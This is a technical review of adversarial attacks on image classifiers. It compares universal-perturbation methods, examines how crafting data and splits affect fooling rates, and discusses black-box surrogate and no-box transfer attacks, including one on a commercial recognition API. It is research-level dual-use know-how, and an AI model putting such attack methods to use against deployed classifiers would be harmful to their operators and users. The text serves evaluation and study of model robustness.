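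The table below compares DM-UAP with five earlier methods at an l-infinity budget of 10/255. Each cell lists two fooling rates on the validation images, first for a perturbation crafted from 10,000 images and then for one crafted from 500. GAP trains a network to generate the perturbation, and AT-UAP alters the crafting images but not the target model.

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
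|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DeepFool | 84%, 49% | 55%, 16% | 75%, 27% | 75%, 26% | 57%, 18% | 69%, 27% |
| GAP | 89%, 84% | 80%, 33% | 85%, 58% | 82%, 61% | 74%, 47% | 82%, 57% |
| Mini-batch gradient ascent | 96%, 89% | 86%, 55% | 93%, 73% | 93%, 65% | 90%, 19% | 92%, 60% |
| SGA | 97%, 95% | 88%, 68% | 98%, 93% | 97%, 91% | 93%, 43% | 95%, 78% |
| AT-UAP | 97%, 94% | 93%, 81% | 97%, 90% | 95%, 88% | 92%, 80% | 95%, 87% |
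| DM-UAP | 97%, 96% | 93%, 88% | 98%, 97% | 98%, 97% | 93%, 84% | 96%, 92% |

*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduces SGA, which adds up the gradients from many small batches before taking their sign. If the gradient for one pixel is −0.02 in one batch and 0.90 in the next, two separate sign steps cancel out, even though the second gradient is much larger. Adding the gradients first gives 0.88, so the pixel moves in the direction set by the second batch.

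The effect of sample size depends mostly on the method. When the crafting set shrinks by a factor of 20, DM-UAP loses about 4 points on average and iterative DeepFool loses 42. The effect also varies by network. With 500 images, AlexNet is easy to fool using almost any of these methods, while ResNet-152 is hard to fool using most of them.

According to the DM-UAP paper's abstract, the method beats the state of the art by 12.1 points with 500 images. That figure is relative to SGA and averages the rates on the attacked network and four others. AT-UAP does better than SGA at this sample size, and DM-UAP beats AT-UAP by 9.7 points on the same measure.

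### Too few images or too few updates

Part of the loss at 500 images may come from making fewer updates to v rather than from the smaller sample. Liu and colleagues ran gradient ascent for 20 passes in batches of 250. That makes 800 updates with 10,000 images but, if they kept the same settings, only 40 with 500. An attacker with 500 images can make more passes to get more updates.

Results with momentum provide some evidence for this explanation. Momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps, which speeds up progress without adding data. In the DM-UAP experiments with perturbations crafted jointly against AlexNet and VGG-16 by gradient ascent, momentum raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 58% to 86% with 500 images, but only from 96% to 97% with 10,000. The 500 images evidently contained much more useful information than plain gradient ascent had extracted.

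Shafahi and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison of sample sizes. They made 100 passes over 500 images, 40 over 1,000 or 2,000, and 10 over larger sets, so runs with 500 and 5,000 images both processed 50,000 images in total. Larger crafting sets still produced much stronger perturbations against Inception-v3. Sample size therefore matters for plain gradient ascent, but probably less than it appears to in the table above.

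Liu and colleagues found that fooling rates on VGG-16 stopped rising beyond a certain number of images, and the DM-UAP experiments showed the same on VGG-19. ImageNet's validation split has five times as many images as the standard crafting set, so an attacker who has it is unlikely to be short of images.

Published rates at 500 images also differ. For GAP on GoogLeNet, Liu and colleagues report 57%, while the DM-UAP experiments found 33%. For SGA on ResNet-152, the figures are 52% and 43%. The samples were different, and some settings may have been too. Differences this large would hide an effect of a few points from the choice of split.

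Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, go further and use no images at all. Working from the target's parameters, they fool the same five networks on 94%, 60%, 93%, 92% and 65% of validation images, and they point out that this often beats SGA with 500 images. It does on four of the five networks, but DM-UAP with 500 images beats it on all five. (Their comparison also lists the fooling rates of Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular-vector method under the wrong networks.)

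All six methods in the table crafted their perturbations from training images and were evaluated on validation images. This is a sound test of whether a perturbation works on new inputs, but it doesn't show whether an attacker with only validation images could craft one, because the attacker in every case had part of the target's training set.

### Class coverage

A larger sample usually includes more classes as well as more images. If 1,000 classes are equally common, 500 random images cover an average of

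1,000 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 394 classes

A thousand images cover about 632 classes, 2,000 cover 865 and 5,000 cover 993.

Shafahi and colleagues observe that their attack became much stronger once the number of images exceeded the number of classes. This gain doesn't appear to require an example of every class, since random samples of a little over 1,000 images still miss about a third of them. Their experiment can't show whether the gain came from covering more classes or from using more images, because both increase together.

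DM-UAP's results show that a perturbation does not need examples of every class. From 500 random images it fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of the validation images, which are spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. Suppose it fooled every image from the 394 or so classes in its sample. To reach 96.8% overall, it must also have fooled at least

(0.968 − 0.394) / 0.606 ≈ 95%

of the images from classes it had never seen.

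Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues may have found the explanation in GoogLeNet's mistakes. Their perturbation made the network assign most images one of a few "dominant labels", which they suspect occupy large regions of image space. If so, the perturbation can work by adding evidence for those few labels, without having to remove the evidence for each of 1,000 classes separately.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, varied the size and diversity of the crafting set separately, and measured how well a new network could learn from the perturbations rather than their fooling rate. They grouped 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as dogs and trucks, and crafted perturbations that push images towards a chosen class. They added these to images, relabelled each image with the chosen class, and trained the new network on the result.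 The original images had no relation to the new labels, so the network could learn about real dogs and trucks only from the perturbations. Its accuracy on unaltered test images, where guessing would give 10%, measures how much generally useful signal the perturbations contain.

| Images used to craft each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

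Limiting the crafting images to one broad class changed accuracy little, from 23.2% with random images to 23.9%. Limiting them to a single ImageNet class raised it to 27.1%.

These numbers suggest that the character of a perturbation changes quickly over the first few dozen images and slowly after that. A perturbation made from a handful of images probably depends on the details of those images, including whether the target has fitted them, while one made from hundreds depends less on any particular image. The numbers don't show how attack strength varies with the number of images, because a perturbation can fool its target even when it contains little signal that a new network could learn from.

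### Whether the target has fitted the crafting images

The remaining difference between the splits is that the target model was trained on the training images. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this to matter little.

They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and their sum, and recorded the network's 1,000 class scores for each. They computed the correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part. A correlation near 1 means the part largely determines the network's response to the sum, and one near 0 means it contributes almost nothing.

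The measure was tested on 1,000 random pairs of ordinary images, with the two images in each pair added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images, and in 96% of those cases the image with the matching label also had the higher correlation.

When a universal perturbation targeting the label "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone. The perturbation dominated the network's output and the image acted almost like background noise, even though the picture looks unchanged to a person. With perturbations crafted for a single image, the image remained dominant.

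If the photograph is only background to the perturbation, it should matter little whether the network is 99.9% or 70% confident about it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training images with photographs from COCO, an unrelated dataset, the average fooling rate of their targeted perturbations on VGG-16 fell from 92.5% to 92.2%. Switching from training to validation images is a much smaller change than switching datasets.

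The argument has some gaps, though:

- The perturbation's dominance was weaker when it had no target label, and most of the benchmark results are for perturbations of that kind.
- Dominance describes a finished perturbation. At the start of crafting v is zero or close to it, so the image decides the response and confident images can still have very small gradients.
- The crafting images are not completely interchangeable, because plain white images and random noise gave worse results than photographs.

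Zhang and colleagues also write that crafting an untargeted perturbation requires the original training set. This seems to follow from their loss function, which lowers the score of each image's true class and so needs images labelled with the target model's classes. Validation images have such labels, so the requirement rules out unrelated photographs but not held-out data.

It is unclear whether training images or held-out images should produce stronger perturbations. Training images can have tiny gradients in an overfitted classifier, which would make them poorly suited to attacks that average raw gradients. But DM-UAP fits a copy of the network to its crafting images and then alters the images, and these two steps together produced stronger perturbations than doing neither. Images that a network has already fitted might therefore be slightly better for crafting. An attacker with held-out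 images can follow the same steps, which would reduce any such advantage.

The ImageNet results of Hayes and Danezis show that held-out images are good enough for a strong attack. The SVD method of Kamath and colleagues had much lower success rates with 64 validation images, but its method and sample size both differ from the benchmark's, so the split is unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of split seems unlikely to have a large effect for standard ImageNet networks. This is an inference, since none of these experiments changed only the split. It is less certain for badly overfitted classifiers, whose training images can lie much further from the decision boundary than held-out images.

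### An experiment that changes only the split

A direct test would be fairly cheap, because it needs no new attack and can use published networks. On ImageNet it could go as follows:

1. Set aside 30 validation images per class as a scoring set of 30,000, and leave it alone until the end.
2. Draw ten images per class from the other 20,000 validation images, and ten per class from the training set.
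3. Craft one perturbation from each sample with the same method, starting point, budget and number of updates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random draws.
5. Score all the perturbations on the scoring set and compare the average fooling rates of the two groups.

The test is worth repeating with 500 images, using the same classes in both samples, because the peculiarities of a sample have more influence when it is small. Small samples also make repetition easier, since the 20,000 spare validation images contain forty separate sets of 500 but only two of 10,000.

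Repeated draws from each split are essential. Over five runs of their targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues found standard deviations ranging from 0.1 points on VGG-19 to 1.5 points on GoogLeNet. If GoogLeNet varied as much in this test, the difference between the two splits' averages would have a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5) = 0.95 points with five draws per split, and the test could easily miss an effect of 2 points. Twenty draws per split would halve the standard error.

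The experimenter should compare fooling rates rather than the perturbations themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took nearly perpendicular perturbations as evidence of diversity, but Park and colleagues suspect that such perturbations often contain much the same signal in a different arrangement.

ImageNet complicates the comparison between splits because its training and validation images differ in places, as with the canoes and kayaks. Crafting images drawn from the validation set therefore match the scoring set slightly better, for reasons unrelated to training.

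A more expensive design removes this problem. The experimenter splits the training set at random into halves A and B, trains one network on each, and crafts perturbations from both halves against both networks. If F_AB is the fooling rate on network A of perturbations crafted from half B, and so on, the effect of using images that the target has fitted is

½ [(F_AA − F_AB) + (F_BB − F_BA)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that network A's fooling rates are 84.0% with half A and 85.0% with half B, and network B's are 86.0% with half B and 86.5% with half A. The average difference between fitted and held-out rates is ½(−1.0 − 0.5) = −0.75 percentage points, so fitted images produce slightly weaker perturbations. Each half serves once as fitted and once as held-out data, so this comparison isn't affected if network B is easier to fool or one half contains better images.

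Ideally the test would include one accurate classifier and one that overfits. It should also include an attack that averages raw gradients and one that normalises each image's gradient first, since by the gradient argument, the effect should be larger with raw gradients.

### Separating crafting images from scoring images

An attacker who crafts from validation images creates a problem for the experimenter, who usually scores on them. Including the crafting images in the scoring set can inflate the result. If a share s of the scoring set also served for crafting, the measured rate is

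s × F_craft + (1 − s) × F_new

where F_craft is the fooling rate on the crafting images and F_new is the rate on new ones.

The overlap between crafting and evaluation images is negligible for the 64 images Kamath and colleagues used, but it can be serious in small experiments. Suppose a perturbation fools 95% of the 500 images used to craft it but only 60% of new images. If the experimenter scores it on 1,000 images that include those 500, the measured fooling rate is 77.5%.

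Leakage also occurs, less obviously, when an experimenter tries several numbers of passes, loss functions or hidden layers and reports whichever does best on the scoring set. The experimenter didn't use the scoring images to craft v, but they still influenced which v was chosen. If ten perturbations all have a true fooling rate of 80% and the experimenter scores each on a separate random set of 1,000 images, the highest score will be about 82% on average. With one shared scoring set the bias is usually smaller, because the ten estimates tend to err in the same direction.

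The solution is to divide the validation split before crafting anything. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which could go into three parts:

| Part | Images per class | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 10 | 10,000 | Computing the perturbation |
| Tuning | 5 | 5,000 | Choosing settings and when to stop |
| Scoring | 35 | 35,000 | Measuring the final fooling rate, once |

The crafting part is as large as the benchmark's usual crafting set, so sample size does not put the attacker at a disadvantage. However, a realistic attacker has no separate tuning set and would have to tune on some of the crafting images.

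Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, similarly split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into two parts, but used them to train and test a classifier that identifies which attack produced a perturbed image. For each of 13 attacks on each of three networks, they drew 4,000 training images from one part and 800 test images from the other. The parts had no images in common, so the classifier could not do well by memorising photographs.

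For a universal perturbation v, it also matters when the images are split. If the attacker crafts v from all 50,000 images and the experimenter splits them afterwards, both parts have already influenced v. Attacks on single inputs don't have this problem, because each perturbation depends only on its own image.

A random split can also leave near-copies in both parts. For example, most of ImageNet's validation images of planetariums show the same building, so some will almost certainly end up in each part. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping all the pictures of one building together. The overlap probably makes little difference to a perturbation that works on nearly every class, but it could matter for an attack on planetariums alone.

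### Sampling error in a fooling rate

Even with a clean scoring set, the measured fooling rate depends on which images happen to be in it. For a measured rate p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A fooling rate of 80% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. On 50,000 images, the margin is 0.35 points.

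| Scoring images | 95% margin at a fooling rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points |
| 35,000 | 0.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.35 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. Keeping 35,000 images for scoring instead of 50,000 therefore costs very little precision. (The bound from Lei and colleagues is wider because it holds for any fooling rate and any sample size, whereas this formula is an approximation that uses the measured rate.)

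Comparing two perturbations on the same images is more precise than comparing them on different images, because images where both perturbations fool the model, or neither does, cancel out. Suppose two perturbations each fool the model on about 80% of 1,000 images, but their results differ on 10% of the images. The margin of error on the difference between their fooling rates is about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images.

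These margins account only for the choice of scoring images. A different crafting set, or a different order of the same images, would produce a different v, and a larger scoring set does not reduce that variation. In the comparison with 10,000 crafting images, DM-UAP fooled ResNet-152 on 92.90% of the validation images, and SGA fooled it on 92.86%. The difference is 20 images out of 50,000, and another random draw of the crafting set could easily reverse it.

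## Training a surrogate classifier on held-out data

An attacker who can't see the target's parameters can't compute its gradients, so the white-box methods for universal perturbations don't work on it directly. The attacker can train a surrogate on held-out examples and attack that. In research papers, the sequence is as follows:

1. The attacker collects held-out examples and labels them, either by hand or by querying the target.
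2. The attacker trains a surrogate on them.
3. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate with a white-box method, such as the fast gradient sign method.
4. The experimenter gives the perturbed input to the target and records whether the target misclassifies it.

The choice of data could matter more for a surrogate than for a white-box universal perturbation. A white-box attacker computes the perturbation on the target itself, so even poorly chosen images lead to a real weakness in the target. A surrogate's weaknesses come from its own training, and the target may not share them.

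### Transfer between two halves of MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and tested whether such examples transfer between models with no training data in common. They split the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST into two halves of 30,000. They trained two small networks, here called A1 and A2, on the first half and one, B1, on the second. A1 and B1 have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while A2 has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network labelled its own half perfectly and misclassified about 2% of the test images.

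For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation of every test image that made the network err, then gave the perturbed images to the other two networks. The perturbations had a root mean square of about 0.06, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Since a minimal perturbation barely crosses the first network's decision boundary, it can easily fail to cross another network's. They therefore repeated the test with every perturbation scaled up to 0.1.

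| Computed on | Tested on | Same training half? | Same architecture? | Error, smallest perturbations | Error, scaled to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | yes | no | 26.2% | 98% |
| A2 | A1 | yes | no | 6.25% | 96% |
| A1 | B1 | no | yes | 5.9% | 43% |
| B1 | A1 | no | yes | 8.2% | 27% |
| A2 | B1 | no | no | 5.1% | 22% |
| B1 | A2 | no | no | 8.2% | 50% |

At the larger size, the perturbations caused error rates of 96% to 98% when the networks shared a training half and 22% to 50% when they didn't. Random noise of size 0.1 caused errors on only 2.6% to 2.8% of the images, so the perturbations clearly do transfer between networks trained on disjoint data, though much less well than between networks trained on the same data. Sharing training data helped far more than sharing an architecture.

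The two halves have the same size and source, so the comparison is close to a direct test of how much less effective a surrogate is when the attacker has held-out data instead of the training set, and it suggests a large loss. However, Szegedy and colleagues trained only three networks and reported no repeat runs. All three networks had also fitted their training images perfectly, and you would expect the exact choice of examples to matter most when networks overfit. The pattern is less clear with the smallest perturbations, because A2's perturbations fooled A1 no more often than B1's did.

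### The linear explanation and its limits

Two networks with no training examples in common can make the same mistakes, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest this is because neural networks behave much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the same source, because otherwise it would not generalise to new examples. A perturbation that works against one set of weights should therefore work against the other. Any perturbation with a positive dot product with the target's loss gradient will raise the loss if it is large enough, so the perturbation doesn't have to be precise.

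The four-pixel classifier of cats and dogs is the target again. Its weights are (1, −1, 1, −1), and it gives the image (100, 90, 110, 100) a total of 20, which means "cat". Suppose the attacker trains a linear surrogate on other pictures and gets the weights (1.2, −0.7, 0.9, 0.2). The sizes are a little off, and the last weight has the wrong sign. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 6 gives the perturbation (−6, 6, −6, −6). This lowers the target's total by 6 + 6 + 6 − 6 = 12, to 8, which still means "cat". With ε = 11 the total falls by 22 to −2, and the label changes to "dog". This attacker needs an ε above 10, compared with 5 for a white-box attacker.

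More generally, if the target's weights all have the same magnitude and the surrogate has a share q of their signs right, the perturbation moves the target's score by

(2q − 1) × ε × m × n

where m is the magnitude of the weights and n the number of inputs. With q = 0.75 the effect is half that of a white-box attack, and with q = 0.5 there is none. A surrogate doesn't need to be a good copy, though. With q = 0.6 the effect is still a fifth of the white-box shift, which can be large when n is 150,528. This also fits the MNIST results, where scaling A1's perturbations up by about two thirds raised B1's error from 5.9% to 43%.

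*Adversarial Example Games* proves a related result for an attacker who knows only that the target is some linear classifier. When the budget limits the l-infinity norm, the best perturbation moves every example by ε in a fixed pattern of signs, towards the other class. The pattern comes from a regularised linear classifier fitted to the examples under attack, so the attacker can work out the best perturbation without knowing which linear classifier the developer trained.

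Some direct evidence suggests that linear behaviour matters. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations of size 0.14 on a heavily regularised linear classifier, and two networks with hidden layers misclassified 47% and 48% of the resulting images. Random noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4% to 5% of images.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation by checking whether different models make the same mistakes. They perturbed MNIST images to fool a deep network, then tested the same images on a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, a highly nonlinear model whose output depends on how close an input is to learned points. When the deep network and the linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

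The linear classifier's closer agreement supports the explanation, but the RBF network's 54.3% is also high for a choice among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the network's behaviour. Alternatively, the perturbations may contain faint but real evidence for the wrong class, as Park and colleagues found for some universal perturbations. Any model trained on data from the same source, linear or not, could learn to use such evidence.

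The test compares kinds of model but doesn't vary the training sample. The linear explanation also doesn't easily explain how much less effective the perturbations were against networks trained on the other half of MNIST. If 30,000 images are enough to learn nearly the same weights, B1 should have been almost as vulnerable to A1's perturbations as A2 was. Networks evidently also pick up weaknesses specific to their training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

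### A surrogate grown from 150 test images

Thirty thousand labelled images is a lot for an attacker to collect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with 150 or fewer images and used the target's predictions as labels. The target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST training images. They could send it inputs and see only the predicted labels.

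They trained a first surrogate on the labelled starting set. They then made a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step λ in the direction given by

x + λ · sign(∂F_c/∂x)

where F_c is the surrogate's output for the class c that the target assigned to x. The target labelled the new images, and they trained the surrogate again on the larger set. The set doubles each time, so after six rounds 100 images become 6,400. The aim is to imitate the target's decision boundaries, so most of the queries go to directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly.

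One starting set had 150 images from the MNIST test split. The target had not trained on them, but they came from the same collection and went through the same preparation as the training images, so a successful attack might depend on that similarity. To rule this out, Papernot and colleagues made a second starting set by writing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.

| Starting set | Accuracy of first surrogate | Accuracy after six rounds | Target's error on perturbed images |
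|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 digits written on a trackpad | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The target misclassified about 5% of digits before any attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 in the l-infinity norm, so each pixel could change by up to about 76 levels out of 255. Changes that large would be conspicuous in a photograph, but a person can still read a black-and-white digit through them.

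The attacker lost only 5.5 points by using the trackpad digits, and some of that loss may be due to having fewer images. This is good evidence that the attack didn't depend on a resemblance between MNIST's two splits. The evidence is weaker on how well the attack would work with only 150 held-out images, because the target also labelled thousands of synthetic images. The starting images mainly give the surrogate examples of plausible inputs. They are still necessary, since surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn from the target's labels.

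Papernot and colleagues also attacked a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, which they had trained on 35,000 images. Two surrogates started from 1,000 test images and reached 71.42% accuracy. A third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the perturbed images, and perturbations from the least accurate surrogate transferred at least as well as those from the others. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well its perturbations transfer.

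The surrogate's architecture had a clearer effect than the starting set. With nine surrogate architectures, all started from 150 MNIST test images, the target's error ranged from 43% to 76% at a budget of 0.4. That range is about six times as wide as the difference between the two starting sets, though Papernot and colleagues call the impact of architecture limited.

### Fractions of the target's training set

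*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) measures how transfer improves as the attacker gets more data, using 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training set. The paper mainly tests nine defences, but it also reports results for an undefended classifier on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The attacker discards the original labels, has the target relabel the images, adds synthetic images as Papernot and colleagues did, and trains a small surrogate. The table gives the undefended target's accuracy under an untargeted iterative attack with momentum, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

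| Share of training set | CIFAR-10 images | Target accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST images | Target accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 79.3% | 600 | 47.5% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 59.7% | 15,000 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 42.6% | 30,000 | 10.7% |
| 75% | 37,500 | 39.2% | 45,000 | 11.4% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 25.9% | 60,000 | 11.1% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the training set is almost as good as all of it. On CIFAR-10, more data keeps helping, and adding the last quarter lowers the target's accuracy by another 13 points.

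Every image in these experiments comes from the target's own training set, so the 50% row doesn't show how an attacker with 25,000 held-out images would do. Each successive row gives the attacker a larger sample and also a larger share of the examples that the target has fitted, and the CIFAR-10 results can't separate these two effects. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker who had 15,000 of the training images gained almost nothing from the other 45,000, but the experiment doesn't show how well 15,000 held-out images would have worked.

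In the MNIST experiment, disjoint data gave much weaker transfer, and the same might happen here. But that attacker couldn't query the target, and queries could reduce the disadvantage. An accurate classifier labels nearly all its training images correctly, so those labels reveal little about it in particular. It makes more mistakes on held-out images (about 7% for this CIFAR-10 target), and a surrogate trained on its labels can learn some of them. This is a guess, because Mahmood and colleagues did not test held-out samples of matching size.

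In one experiment, the attacker had the whole training set with its original labels but couldn't query the target. Under this attack, the target's accuracy was 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and 35.1% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, this attacker did about as well as one with queries and 75% of the data, but on Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with queries and only 25% of the data did much better. Query access and the synthetic images it makes possible can therefore help an attacker more than the rest of the training set.

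### No queries and twenty images

The no-box attacker has no such help, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues has at most 20 images to train each surrogate. An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images mostly memorises them. When Li and colleagues computed perturbations on such classifiers, eight ImageNet target models still labelled an average of 81% of the perturbed images correctly.

They replaced the classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then produces another image from the compressed version. Their best method is *prototypical reconstruction*. The attacker picks one image from each of two classes as that class's prototype, p₀ or p₁, and trains the network g to turn every image into the prototype of its class by minimising

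(1/n) Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − p_yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the class of image xᵢ. If the first class is canoes, for example, the network must output the same picture of a canoe whichever canoe it receives. It can do this only if it learns to tell the classes apart. Each training image also gives it a whole picture to match instead of a single label, which probably explains why it overfits less. On new images from the two classes, these surrogates were right 73% of the time, compared with 64% to 68% for ordinary classifiers. To attack an image, they look for a perturbation that moves the network's output away from the correct prototype and towards the other one.

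The table gives the average accuracy of the eight targets at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, so lower is again better for the attacker.

| Surrogate | Training images | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Autoencoder that copies its input | 20 | 57.8% |
| Autoencoder that turns rotated images upright | 20 | 45.4% |
| Prototypical, one pair of prototypes | 20 | 33.9% |
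| Prototypical, 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the targets' training set | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

The best prototypical surrogates beat the ResNet-50 surrogate on seven of the eight targets. The exception is ResNet-152, which belongs to the same family as ResNet-50.

The comparison doesn't establish that 20 validation images are more useful than the whole training set, because Li and colleagues finished their own attack with 100 steps of a technique designed to improve transfer but apparently used only a basic iterative attack on the ResNet-50. The result does show that a strong attack is possible with very few held-out images, at least with a large budget. The attack takes a lot of computation because the attacker trains a new surrogate for each image.

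They also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system, training each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. At a budget of 0.1, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, close to the 14.29% they achieved with a surrogate trained on millions of faces. At a budget of 0.08, accuracy fell to 33.67% with the ten-photograph surrogates and 21.85% with the other, so the larger dataset gave a clear advantage only at the smaller budget.

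The no-box attacker in *Adversarial Example Games* has the examples to perturb and a separate reference dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method improved on earlier attacks by an average of 29.9% in relative terms against undefended targets, and by 47.2% against targets trained to resist perturbations. These figures compare attack methods, so they don't measure what the attacker would gain from having the training set.

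### Smoothness and similarity to the target

A surrogate's accuracy is only weakly linked to how well its perturbations transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on two other properties that may make a good surrogate.

*Gradient similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's loss gradient and the target's at the same input. It equals 1 if both models are most sensitive to the same pattern of changes and 0 if the patterns are perpendicular. *Smoothness* describes how slowly the surrogate's own gradient changes as the input moves. The measure used is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and a smaller value means a smoother model. The gradient at the original image remains a good guide some distance away if the surrogate is smooth, but an attack on a rough surrogate can exploit small local features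 that the target doesn't have.

They prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer that includes a penalty proportional to

√(2 − 2S)

where S is the lowest gradient similarity over all inputs. The square root is 0 when S = 1, about 0.45 when S = 0.9 and 1 when S = 0.5. A single input on which the models disagree can therefore make the bound very weak, so it is more useful for showing which properties matter than for predicting a success rate.

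Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget makes a network a better surrogate, but a large budget makes it a worse one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. As the budget grows, the network becomes smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients become less like those of an ordinarily trained target, which hurts transfer. The gain in smoothness matters more at small budgets, and the loss of similarity matters more at large ones.

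They attribute the loss of gradient similarity to a change in the data distribution, because perturbed training images no longer look like natural ones. Four common ways of altering the training data or its labels, such as blending pairs of images, also reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse. The alterations that made surrogates most accurate on new images also made transfer worst. This agrees with the traffic-sign experiment, in which the least accurate surrogate transferred at least as well as the others.

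On this account, held-out data suit a surrogate because they come from the same distribution as the target's training set. If the two architectures match, the surrogate's gradients differ from the target's only because of the particular training examples and the randomness of training. But we can't tell from this account how much the particular examples matter, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues by default train the surrogate and the target on the same training set, altered at most by their training methods.

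### Transfer studies that share the training set

This arrangement is common. According to *Adversarial Example Games*, earlier transfer attacks had to start from a model pretrained on the same dataset as the target.

The more recent *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) appears to do the same. It compared surrogates with and without adversarial training, using eight surrogates to compute perturbations of up to 16 pixel levels for 2,000 ImageNet validation images. The perturbed images were then tested on 16 larger targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

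| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both kinds of target. Their training used perturbations of at most 2 pixel levels, so the result fits the finding that a little robustness helps. The 13.16% is less striking than it looks, because most of the adversarially trained networks correctly label only 57% to 69% of clean validation images.

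The attacker in this experiment perturbs validation images, which the surrogates did not train on. Awad and colleagues took the ordinary networks from a public collection of pretrained models, which were almost certainly trained on the ImageNet training set. For the adversarially trained networks, they report 5,004 batches of 256 images per pass through the data, or 1,281,024 images, which is almost exactly the size of the ImageNet training set. The surrogates and targets therefore almost certainly share their training data.

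The comparison between kinds of surrogate may well hold for an attacker with only held-out data, since all the surrogates had the same advantage, but the success rates are probably higher than that attacker would achieve. It is hard to judge how much higher from the MNIST experiment, because its small networks had fitted their training images perfectly and standard ImageNet networks usually have not. An attacker who trained a surrogate from scratch on the ImageNet validation split would also have only 50 images per class, compared with about 1,280 in the training set, which could easily matter more than the lack of shared examples.

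## Perturbations made from other datasets or from no data

Validation data gives an attacker little advantage if other data, or no data, works almost as well. Researchers have tested this by replacing the target's data with unrelated photographs or artificial patterns, or by using no data. White-box universal perturbations often lose little effectiveness, as long as the method suits the substitute. The effect on surrogate models is harder to judge, because the two main studies of mismatched data never trained a surrogate on held-out examples from the target's own source.

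### Photographs from another dataset

Zhang and colleagues crafted targeted universal perturbations, which push every image towards one class t of the attacker's choice. They repeated these steps 1,000 times:

1. Draw 32 photographs at random from any collection.
2. Add the current perturbation v to each one and run the target network on the results.
3. Change v so that the network's score for class t rises on average, then bring v back within the budget.

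The loss for one photograph x is

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Cᵢ(x + v) − Cₜ(x + v), −κ)

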